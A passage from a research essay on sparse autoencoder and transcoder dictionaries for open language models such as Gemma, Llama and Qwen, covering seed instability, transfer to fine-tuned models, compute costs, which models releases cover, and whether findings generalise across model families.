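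Their explanation is that several concepts may all lie in one plane of the activation space. Many pairs of directions describe the same plane, so two runs can find the plane but represent it with different directions. In an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, the ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run and the others in about a quarter of them. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run lay in much the same subspace as those of another, which fits this explanation but does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

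One run is probably enough for a study that uses a dictionary as a whole, for instance to measure how well it reconstructs activations. It is not enough for a claim about one particular feature, because the researcher doesn't know whether that feature belongs to the stable half. A convincing label doesn't show that it does. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, although few of the features reappeared with another seed. Longer training doesn't remove the instability either, since about 8% of features in their main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. They could build a more stable dictionary, but this meant pooling the features that recurred across several runs.

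DeepMind has supplied some of these runs in Gemma Scope 2. The extra seeds cover the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, but for single-layer dictionaries they cover only four layers of each model. In the 27B model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 out of 62. A researcher who is free to choose the layer can work at one of these and check a finding without training a second dictionary, but checking a finding about layer 25 requires training one, which takes about a day on eight older chips at the size and speed reported for the first Gemma Scope.

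#### Whether a shorter run would do

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much text an SAE needs for training. They trained SAEs of four designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less text came close to the others in reconstruction and several other tests, such as whether a single feature can identify a given concept, and did better on some tests.

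For one common design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens of training, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Weaker matches could be misleading. One feature that responded to medical terms was matched with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same seed. With different seeds, the agreement would probably be even lower.

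A group that only needs good reconstruction can save a lot of compute on a dictionary, but a group that wants to check a particular feature independently should expect to do a full training run.

### Fine-tuned models

Developers usually train a base model further to make it follow instructions, and many users then fine-tune it for their own purposes. Each round of training changes the model's activations, so a dictionary trained on the base model may no longer fit them.

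Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base model also work on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 responses, replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much worse its next-token predictions became. The base-model SAEs worsened predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. They did less well on a stricter measure, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE fails to explain. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token.

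This is good news for many users, and Llama Scope found similar results for Llama 3.1 8B. But both measures are averages over all tokens, so a new feature that is active only when the model refuses a request would barely affect either. A safety researcher might be looking for exactly that feature. DeepMind evidently thought it worth providing dictionaries for instruction-tuned models too, since Gemma Scope 2 includes one to match every base-model dictionary.

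Publishers can't do this for models that users fine-tune themselves. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, took the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 examples each and the last only 50. Chopra then passed activations from before and after through the same Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. The table gives the similarity at layer 22 at the end of training, for the dictionary with 262,000 features:

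| Fine-tuning task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.96)} \approx 0.28$ apart, so the activation has moved by more than a quarter of its length. A dictionary can magnify this change, because a feature that falls slightly below its threshold drops to zero.

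Chopra treats the fall in similarity as a real change in what the model represents, since the dictionary stayed the same. The fall could also mean that the dictionary describes the fine-tuned model badly. If the model has changed which of its old features it uses, the released dictionary is a good way to find out which ones. If the model has acquired new features, the dictionary can express them only as mixtures of old ones, and the researcher needs a new dictionary. Researchers also disagree about the earlier evidence. Lieberum and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that dictionaries transfer to fine-tuned models, whereas Chopra cites Kissane and colleagues as evidence that the transfer is fragile.

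Checking whether a dictionary still fits a fine-tuned model takes fairly little compute. The user runs the model on a sample of relevant text and compares the dictionary's reconstruction error with its error on the base model. If the error is much higher on the fine-tuned model, the user can continue training the released dictionary on that model's activations, as McDougall and colleagues did for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Starting from the released dictionary reduces the training required, but the user still needs enough memory and computing power to run the model and train a dictionary.

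### Concepts that the dictionary never learned

An SAE can only learn features for concepts that occur in its training text. Lieberum and colleagues measured how well the Gemma Scope SAEs preserve the model's predictions on different parts of a large public text collection. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the SAEs did worst on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. Someone studying how Gemma 2 handles Finnish may therefore need a dictionary trained on more Finnish.

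Rare concepts have a similar problem. A concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens will appear about 80 times in the 8 billion tokens used to train a dictionary. A feature for it would improve the reconstruction on only those 80 tokens, so training will probably use the space for something more common. McDougall and colleagues used public chat prompts for the chat models in Gemma Scope 2, so situations that ordinary users seldom create, such as a model working alone on a long programming task, are presumably less well represented.

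A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but its extra features may not cover the ones a smaller dictionary misses. Lieberum and colleagues think that a large SAE may learn common combinations of features it already has, because using one feature for "red car" rather than separate features for "red" and "car" reduces the number of active features. A researcher who downloads a million-feature dictionary may therefore get many finer versions of familiar concepts but not the one they need.

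The choice of training text also affects features in ways that are hard to predict. Ghosh and colleagues compared a random sample of activations with one chosen for variety, in which each new activation was as far as possible from those already selected. The varied sample gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of the comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. A group that trains its own dictionary can choose text that suits its question instead of relying on the single mixture a publisher had to choose for everybody.

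This objection is weaker when the researcher already knows which concept is missing, because training a probe for it is then usually quicker than training a new dictionary.

### Research on training methods

Anyone who invents a new kind of dictionary has to train it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, studies a change to SAE training and uses the matching test from Paulo and Belrose to measure how consistent the features are between seeds. Released dictionaries would not have been enough for this study, because the dictionaries it tested did not exist yet and each version had to be trained with at least two seeds.

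The compute for this kind of research can be surprisingly small, however. If Gerasimov and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, each of their SAEs has about 25 million parameters, and running the first eight layers of the model involves about 57 million more. With 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for running a model, all 96 runs together take

$$96 \times 10^{9} \times (6 \times 25 \times 10^{6} + 2 \times 57 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

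Training a single SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B takes about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations, not counting the work of producing the activations. That is more than a study with 96 small dictionaries uses. Small models use chips less efficiently, so the study's advantage is smaller in hours than in computation, but a university group could still run it.

A method that works on GPT-2 may not work on a model a hundred times as large. Groups that can't afford to check depend on laboratories to try their ideas on larger models.

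### What groups can train for themselves

Several techniques reduce the compute needed for training. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024, University of Milan-Bicocca and London School of Economics) lets neighbouring layers share a dictionary. The method measures the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then repeatedly merges the closest groups of layers. It stops at the smallest number of groups for which the largest angle within a group is, on average, below a set limit. Each group then gets one SAE, trained on activations from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

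If producing the activations costs $A$ and training one dictionary costs $T$, then using $G$ dictionaries for $L$ layers saves

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}.$$

For Gemma 2 9B, one full pass through the model takes about 3.2 times as much computation as training one large dictionary on the same text. Training 21 dictionaries shared among its 42 layers, instead of one per layer, would therefore save $1 - (3.2 + 21)/(3.2 + 42)$, or about 46%, of the computation.

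Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters and saved up to half the training compute, with slightly worse reconstruction. The fairest comparison is with a smaller, separate SAE for each layer, using the same total compute. On Pythia 1B, the shared SAEs increased the model's prediction loss by 6.4% and the small separate ones by 8.1%. On Pythia 160M, dividing the layers into equal groups gave a lower loss than grouping them by similarity, so measuring similarity may not always be worthwhile. Sharing also has a drawback for researchers who study one layer closely, because a concept that appears only in that layer makes up a smaller part of the training data.

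Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Instruct suite on 14 GPUs, a number some universities also have. The suite covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the first nine of the 8B model's 36 layers, where the model's answer is probably not yet determined. He et al. describe training a comprehensive suite for large models as "still highly resource-intensive".

Groups with few GPUs can train cross-layer transcoders with EleutherAI's clt-training library, but memory is still a problem. The smaller of the two transcoders that circuit-tracer offers for Gemma 2 2B has 426,000 features and about 13 billion decoder parameters. Training normally requires storing each parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At 2 bytes per number, that takes about 106 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Time is less of an obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a run on this model takes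 210 H100 hours, which is about nine days on one chip or just over two days on four. A small group can manage that if it gets the settings right within a few attempts. For the 9B model, their estimate comes to about 40 days on four chips.

### Three projects as illustrations

The share of a project's compute that a release saves varies greatly. The illustrative estimates below count the operations for running models and training dictionaries, but leave out failed attempts, labelling and evaluation.

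**Steering with a known feature.** A student wants to strengthen one feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and see how the model's answers change. The model has 2.6 billion parameters, and half of its layers have to run to produce the activations. An SAE with 16,000 features has about 75 million parameters, and DeepMind trained SAEs of this size on 4 billion tokens. Without a release, the student would first need

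$$4 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 1.3 \times 10^{9} + 6 \times 75 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

The experiment itself might use 1,000 prompts at ten strengths, with 200-token answers, which comes to 2 million tokens, or about $10^{16}$ operations. The release removes 99.9% of the project's total compute.

This figure holds only if the student would otherwise have trained an SAE. If the aim is only to change the model's behaviour in a known way, the student could compute a steering vector from a few hundred examples, which takes less computation than the experiment. The release then saves almost no compute, and the choice between the released dictionary and a steering vector depends on which steers better.

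**Explaining a fine-tuned model from a family without dictionaries.** A hospital has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, and a research group wants to trace why it gives certain advice. No released dictionary fits. The group needs a transcoder for each layer, and chooses 32,000 features and a billion training tokens, the amount that both Ghilardi and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues used. With activations of 4,096 numbers, each transcoder has about 270 million parameters, so training takes

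$$10^{9} \times (2 \times 8 \times 10^{9} + 32 \times 6 \times 270 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

This assumes that the group trains all 32 transcoders at once. If it can fit only one in memory at a time, it has to run the model again for each, which makes the total compute four to five times as large. Released dictionaries do not reduce this compute, although the group can still use circuit-tracer and published training code. If the hospital had started from Llama 3.1 8B, the group would be better off because it could test the Llama Scope transcoders and, if necessary, train them further.

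A group that wants to compare four SAE architectures at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with two sizes, two sparsity levels and three seeds, needs 48 training runs. If each run uses 500 million tokens, as the longest run in the study by Ghosh and colleagues did, saving the activations once for all the runs takes about 2.3 terabytes. The 48 runs need about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations in total.

Gemma Scope includes only one of the four kinds of SAE, so it could replace at most 12 of the 48 runs. But DeepMind trained its SAEs on different text, with 8 to 16 times as many tokens and a single seed. If they did better, the group couldn't tell whether the architecture or the data was responsible. For a fair comparison, the group has to do all 48 runs itself.

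| Project | Operations without a release | Operations with a release | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a known feature | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $10^{16}$ | 99.9%, or almost none if a steering vector would do |
| Fine-tuned model, uncovered family | $6.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{19}$ | None |
| Comparing architectures | $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ | None in a fair comparison |

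None of the three totals is much larger than the $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations for one large Gemma Scope dictionary. These projects need a few days on a small group of chips, or perhaps a few weeks with mistakes. So the case for independent compute is strong, but mostly for modest amounts, enough to train dozens of small dictionaries or a few large ones.

### Data that would show how much compute releases replace

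Three made-up projects can't show which kind of project is most common. A survey of interpretability researchers could cover what they trained for their last few papers, what they downloaded, and which projects they gave up for lack of compute. The last question matters because abandoned projects leave no publications to count. Researchers could also sample papers from before and after July 2024, when the first Gemma Scope appeared, and record whether the dictionaries were downloaded or newly trained and how many GPU hours the work took. If releases replace independent compute, the hours per paper should fall for comparable questions. The hours might instead stay the same while the questions become more ambitious, which would be a different benefit.

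It is unclear whether anyone has collected such data. The Hugging Face landing page for Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al.) shows no download count, and a count there would be of little use because the page holds no weights. Counts for each dictionary would be more useful. If nearly everyone downloaded one or two middle layers, most users would each be saving about a day of training, and the part of the suite that took more compute to train would go mostly unused.

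## Who chooses the supported models, and whether research follows them

A group that downloads feature dictionaries must choose from models that others have covered, whereas training its own would let it study any open-weight model it can afford to run. If many researchers depend on downloads, the few organisations that publish dictionaries may indirectly decide which models the field understands. Defenders of the releases can answer that interpretability researchers concentrated on a few models long before anyone published a suite of dictionaries, and that Gemma 2 9B is a better choice than GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

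How serious the worry is depends on who picks the models, and on whether researchers would have picked differently without the releases.

### Who picks the models

Google and Alibaba each released feature dictionaries for their own model family. DeepMind was open about wanting its release to influence researchers. In announcing the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they hoped to "make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". They also hoped researchers would move from small models to modern ones and work on problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

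A developer is well placed to train dictionaries for its own models, because its engineers know the architecture and it can use the same kind of text the model was trained on. It probably also benefits from releasing them, because outsiders then study its models at their own expense. Google, for example, has the most use for whatever outsiders learn about Gemma's faults.

Anthropic can't attract outside researchers to Claude in this way, because it doesn't release Claude's parameters. Its fellows wrote circuit-tracer for models built by other companies, and Hanna trained transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3. The Fudan group chose Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A group that supports someone else's model tends to choose one that many people already use, so in these cases the model's popularity may have led to the dictionaries rather than resulted from them.

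The hosts also select which models to include. Neuronpedia adds much of its material through partnerships, and its blog lists collaborations with Anthropic in June 2025, January 2026 and May 2026, with Google DeepMind and NDIF in January 2026, and later with the MIT Media Lab. But partnerships don't seem to be the main limit on which models appear. In June 2026, Neuronpedia announced a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads (the units within a layer's attention step) across 37 models, and it later offered 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Every language model of this type already has attention heads and neurons, so nobody has to train anything first. Neuronpedia computes attribution graphs for far fewer models, probably because the graphs need transcoders, which somebody has to pay to train.

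NDIF is publicly funded to support research on the largest open models, which the publishers of dictionary suites have so far left out. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, a short memo from the Northeastern team, Bau (2024) explains that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF so that academics can run experiments on very large open-weight models, such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. He thinks most academics can't do such research on their own once a model exceeds about 100 billion parameters.

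### Funding, licences and what happens if a host closes

Researchers who build several years of work on a shared resource need to know whether it will remain available. The likelihood differs between files, websites and computing services.

Dictionary files are the safest. Google released Gemma Scope under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the files as long as they give credit. If Google took the files down, anyone with a copy could legally put them back up. The Gemma 2 models come under separate, more restrictive terms that Google wrote. Researchers have to check both sets of terms, since a dictionary is of little use without its model. Bau considers it a drawback that developers can't recall an open model after people start to misuse it, but this also protects researchers who depend on the model.

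Neuronpedia's position is harder to judge from outside. Its donation page, *Decode*, collects money for the website and for SAELens, a library for working with SAEs. Ashgro Inc hosts the project. The only donor listed on the page is David Chanin, who works on SAELens. A site that runs a 70-billion-parameter model for free must have larger sources of support, but the page doesn't list them.

If Neuronpedia closed, another group could legally restore its dashboards and labels, because the site publishes its code and data under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. It would be harder for the group to replace the machines that compute graphs for free. Links to the site would also break, so readers of a paper that links to an interactive graph there would lose access to it unless the graph was also saved elsewhere.

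NDIF's main contribution is its hardware, which cannot be copied the way software can. Its software is open, and the eDIF pilot showed that a university can install it, but hosting Llama 3.1 405B would take more than twice the memory of the pilot's server.

Researchers would at least keep their experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the intervention graph so that a user can save it as a text file, track its versions and send it to a different server. Anyone with enough GPUs to run the same model could then repeat the work. Bau describes the NSF-funded service as a pilot and expects that several providers will eventually offer models through the same interface. Losing one provider would then matter much less.

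### Model choice before the suites

The available surveys only indirectly support the usual account that GPT-2 Small and Pythia dominated interpretability research before July 2024. Some of the best-known work fits this account, including a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to identify who receives something in a sentence.

A survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found a growing gap between the models that researchers study and the models that developers release. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability and removed surveys, library reports, papers from before 2019 and papers on closed or custom-built models, which left 184. For each paper, they recorded the largest model it studied. This overstates the size of the models researchers mostly worked on, because a paper that did nearly all its work on GPT-2 Small and one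 check on a 7-billion-parameter model counts as a study of the larger one.

They then sorted the papers by the model's size and exam score. The results show that researchers used small models, but not which small models. They published their data, so someone could count the same papers by model name.

There is a count by name for one neighbouring topic. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what language models know about syntax, published up to July 2025, and extracted 3,074 separate results:

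| Model | Share of results |
|---|---|
| BERT | 30% |
| BERT and its variants | 58% |
| The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) | 62% |

BERT is a Google model from 2018. The shares refer to results, so an article that tests BERT on ten kinds of sentence contributes more than one that tests it on a single kind. Only 140 of the articles examine a model's internal mechanisms, and the rest measure its behaviour or train probes. Even so, the results are heavily concentrated on BERT, and this happened without any suite of feature dictionaries for it. Graichen and colleagues think researchers chose BERT mainly because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions. They also see a recent shift towards a broader and more deliberate choice of models.

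*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) studies whether models learn artificial languages that no human could acquire. It defends the use of one small model, GPT-2 Small, by comparing it to the white mice used in biology. Researchers can control every detail of its training because it is open and small. A much stronger model might learn an impossible language by memorising it, which would hide any preference it has for natural ones.

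This is a good reason for researchers who train models themselves, but it doesn't apply to someone studying how an assistant decides to refuse a request, because GPT-2 Small was never trained to refuse requests. So the older convention was partly due to habit and limited hardware, and partly a sensible choice for certain questions.

### Signs that research follows the releases

Of the 138 studies using SAEs in a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, 119 date from 2025 or 2026. The survey sorts studies by how they obtained their dictionaries and what they did with them, and charts the number in each combination. In 64 studies, the researchers adopted or compared existing dictionaries and used them to describe a model's features. Each study counts at most once per combination, so at least 64 of the 138, or 46%, worked with existing dictionaries. The true figure is higher if some studies used existing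 dictionaries only for other purposes, such as steering.

Lamsiyah and colleagues don't include a count of studies by model, although their survey's online register has a field for it. The survey's text allows a rough count, since it names the general-purpose language model used in 15 of the studies it discusses. That count excludes speech recognisers, embedding models, board-game models, and papers that mainly released dictionaries.

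| Model | Studies, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gemma, mostly Gemma 2 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1 |

Some studies used several models and appear in more than one row. One of the seven Llama studies gives its model as Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another. Twelve of the 15 studies used Gemma or Llama 3.1 8B, the models covered by the first two suites, and none used Pythia.

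The count is small, and Lamsiyah and colleagues probably gave more detail about studies that were easy to compare, which would favour common models. The count is still roughly what one would expect if research followed the releases.

Some researchers say that availability influenced their choices. For *CE-Bench* (2025), which measures how interpretable an SAE's features are, Gulko, Peng and Kumar used dictionaries that others had released, partly to avoid the cost of training and partly to make their results comparable with an earlier benchmark.

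*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an audit of feature labels across languages, scripts and rewordings, deliberately uses standard released models and dictionaries to test what practitioners actually use. It studies Gemma 3 27B with Gemma Scope 2, repeats the main analyses on the 1B and 12B models, and checks the results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. This is clearly the right choice for an audit. It also shows how a convention sustains itself, since widely used dictionaries attract studies that give the next group another reason to use them.

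The same audit supports the defenders of the releases. The researchers examined all 62 layers of its main model, which has more than 200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Without the released dictionaries, they would have had to train one for each layer before starting. In this case the release seems to have made a much larger model practical to study.

Availability can also determine which parts of a model researchers examine. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a test of methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. CLaS-Bench had SAEs for only five of the model's 32 layers, while a simpler method that works directly on activations could use any layer and scored about twice as high. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the SAEs caused the gap, because the two methods had different layers to choose from and the team selected settings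 for each separately. A dictionary for every layer would have removed the difference in available layers.

Some researchers also seem to use unsupported models when their question requires it. Twelve of the 138 studies are mainly about speech or multimodal models, and 11 of those date from 2026. One team applied SAEs to the speech recogniser Whisper, which none of the four suites covers.

Other researchers use a supported model even when they have to train their own dictionaries. BatchTopK was a new kind of SAE in 2024, so its inventors had to train their own, and they tested it on Gemma 2 2B as well as GPT-2 Small. They may have wanted to compare it with the JumpReLU SAEs that DeepMind had released for Gemma 2 2B, or they may have found that model a convenient size.

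### Separating a release from the model's popularity

Gemma 2 2B would probably have attracted researchers without any dictionaries, because it was new, capable for its size and small enough to run on a free GPU. To show that releases steer research, one would have to check whether researchers' use of a model grew more after its dictionaries were released than their use of similar models that had no release at that time.

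The first Gemma Scope is poorly suited to testing whether research follows the supported models, because researchers had almost no time with the models before the dictionaries came out. Google released Gemma 2 2B on the same day as the dictionaries and the 9B model only about five weeks earlier. Llama 3.1 8B was available for about three months before its dictionaries, which is still less time than most studies take.

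Qwen3 offers a better test. Alibaba released the models in April 2025 and Qwen-Scope in May 2026. The 8B and 14B models both had transcoders in circuit-tracer before then, but Qwen-Scope added SAEs only for the 8B one. If $n$ is the number of papers on a model in the year before or after the release, an estimate of the effect is

$$n_{8\text{B}}^{\text{after}} - n_{8\text{B}}^{\text{before}} \times \frac{n_{14\text{B}}^{\text{after}}}{n_{14\text{B}}^{\text{before}}}.$$

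Suppose the number of papers on the 8B model rose from 40 to 70, and the number on the 14B model rose from 20 to 30. Without the release, the number on the 8B model might also have grown by half, to 60. The remaining 10 papers would be the effect of the release.

This estimate assumes that interest in the two models would have grown at the same rate without the release. The estimate would be too high if the release drew researchers away from the 14B model, because it would then have slowed the growth of research on the comparison model. Adding models from other families to the comparison would help detect this. The count would need to run well into 2027, since researchers who started with the new SAEs in May 2026 may take a year to publish.

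Even if the effect is clear, the 10 extra papers might come from people who would otherwise have studied the 14B model, or from people who couldn't otherwise have done this kind of research at all. Only the first group has been steered away from another model. Shares can mislead for the same reason. If 100 papers study older models and a release leads to 50 additional papers on Gemma, the older models' share falls from 100% to 67%, although nobody has stopped studying them.

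Studies that don't need dictionaries could help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who trains a probe gains nothing directly from Qwen-Scope. If probe papers also shifted towards the 8B model after May 2026, the release would have changed the field's default model, as critics fear. If only SAE papers shifted, the release would look more like it had removed an obstacle.

Much of the groundwork exists, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Graichen and colleagues, and Lamsiyah and colleagues all published the data behind their surveys. The Lamsiyah survey can't show a change by itself, because only 19 of its 138 studies date from 2024 or earlier. Citation and download counts would be easier to collect, but authors often cite a release only as background, and a single user can download the same files many times. The evidence so far shows that many researchers use the supported models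 and that some chose them because of the dictionaries. It doesn't show how many would otherwise have chosen another model.

### What common dictionaries make comparable

If two groups each test their own dictionaries with their own measure of interpretability, and one reports better features, the difference could come from the measures, the dictionaries or the models. Nobody can tell which without repeating one of the studies.

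*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, reduces this problem because Karvonen and colleagues released dictionaries with it. Later researchers can test a new measure on the same dictionaries and compare the scores. Gulko, Peng and Kumar did this for *CE-Bench*. They took 48 released SAEs that already had SAEBench interpretability scores, scored them with their own method, and used three statistics to measure how well the two sets of scores agreed. Any disagreement had to come from the methods, since the dictionaries were identical. Gulko and colleagues then scored another 45 released SAEs that had no public SAEBench score.

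If they had used their own dictionaries, they would have had to train 48 of them and run both benchmarks on each. They would also have had less variety, because the released SAEs cover several models and designs. For this kind of research, I think the gain from convergence is large and hard to get any other way.

Researchers who study the same model may still use different dictionaries. Llama 3.1 8B has Llama Scope, Goodfire's SAE and a collection called OpenSAE, which one study in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues used to look for grammatical features. Two groups studying this model can therefore have no features in common.

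When groups do share a dictionary, their results can all depend on chance in one training run. Training with another seed can produce quite different features, so ten studies of one Gemma Scope dictionary may all agree about a feature that a second run would not have found. Because the studies use independent prompts and methods but the same dictionary, they provide good evidence about that dictionary and weaker evidence about Gemma. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 help, but only for the layers and dictionary types that have them.

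### What the common models leave out

The supported models are already ageing. Three of the studies counted above appeared in 2026 and used Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model that Google has since followed with Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Part of the delay is the normal time it takes to do and publish research, and part is the time researchers wait for the dictionaries. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, while Qwen-Scope came out 13 months after the Qwen3 models. A group that needs a full suite and then spends nine months on its own study will publish on Gemma 3 at least a year and a half after the model appeared.

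An older model can be as good a subject as a newer one. The way transformers store facts may not change much between generations, and a model that many people have studied is easier to study further. But researchers can't use Gemma 2 to examine abilities it lacks, such as the long written reasoning newer models produce before they answer.

Researchers who use Gemma instead of Pythia also give up some advantages. EleutherAI published Pythia's training data and checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers can trace how a mechanism develops and which text might have caused it. Google published neither for Gemma. A group studying how features form during training might be better off training its own dictionaries on Pythia, even though Gemma is the stronger model and has better tools.

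Of the four suites, only Qwen-Scope covers mixture-of-experts models, a newer design. It has no transcoders, so it can't be used to trace how those models produce an answer. NDIF can run DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model far larger than any in the suites.

The largest omission is closed models, which include the most capable and most widely used ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that their developers could host these models for researchers. Bau's memo also describes a neutral host that would limit how much data could leave the server. If the limit were low enough, stealing the parameters would require the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or even years, which would give the host time to notice.

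A rough calculation shows what this would mean for research. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. For the theft to take six months, all users together could download no more than

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 125\ \text{kilobytes per second}.$$

This is enough for experiments that return a few numbers per prompt, such as activation patching, but far too little for training dictionaries elsewhere. Even for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, one activation is about 8 kilobytes, so users could download about 15 per second in total. At that rate, collecting the 8 billion that DeepMind used for a typical dictionary would take about 16 years. Researchers would have to train on the host's machines or wait for the developer to supply the dictionaries. With closed models, the developer would therefore have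 even more say than it does now over which dictionaries exist.

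## Whether findings carry over to other models

Having so many groups study Gemma and Llama does little harm, and even saves effort, if other models work much like these two families. If they don't, little of what the field is learning applies to the models most people use.

A finding can carry over in several ways. Two models may have similar features, they may perform a task with similar circuits, or a researcher may be able to apply one model's dictionary and labels to the other. Each can be true without the others. For example, two models might both have a feature for Texas, but one uses it to get from Dallas to Austin while the other has memorised the answer. Even if both use it, the feature's number in one dictionary doesn't help anyone find it in the other, because separately trained dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of models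 that write code, points out.

### Similar features

The best evidence that different models learn similar features comes from Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one model's dictionary with the feature in the other's whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or shared no top word, and kept only one-to-one pairs. They then measured how similarly the paired features were arranged in the two activation spaces, using a score that is 1 if a linear transformation can line up the two arrangements perfectly.

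The Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the 9B model scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero.

But usually only about 20% of the feature pairs passed the filter, so the result is weak evidence about most features. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared closely related models. Even for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they kept only 7% of the pairs and got a score of 0.3.

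Two dictionaries for the same model disagree when their seeds differ, so finding few matches between different models' dictionaries doesn't prove that the models differ. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared both cases by pairing each feature with its best match in another dictionary. The median correlation was 0.77 between two dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B with different seeds, and 0.45 between dictionaries for different models. This is the clearest evidence against the view that models have mostly the same features, although it rests on one pair of seeds and one layer per model.

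At Alibaba, He and colleagues take the successive releases for Gemma, Llama and Qwen as evidence that SAE features reflect how language models work in general. The releases show that researchers can find readable features in each family, but that could be true even if the families had few features in common.

To settle the question, researchers could train several dictionaries with different seeds for each of five or more model families, all on the same public text. If features are universal, dictionaries for different families should match about as well as dictionaries for the same model. Researchers would also need to intervene on the matched features because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a recurring feature's label isn't necessarily accurate.

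### Similar circuits

In Hanna and colleagues' Dallas experiment, a circuit carried over from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Gemma 2 2B. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence from arithmetic, reporting that circuits for modular arithmetic, which works with remainders after division, were 52% to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Almost half of the structure could therefore differ between models, even on a task with an unusually clean mathematical definition.

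The strongest contrary evidence comes from Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu tested three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. One of the four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Xu selected groups of attention heads by what they attend to, replaced each head's output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy:

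| Heads switched off | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name (John) | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the correct name (Mary) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Accuracy before the change | 90% | 88% | 59% |

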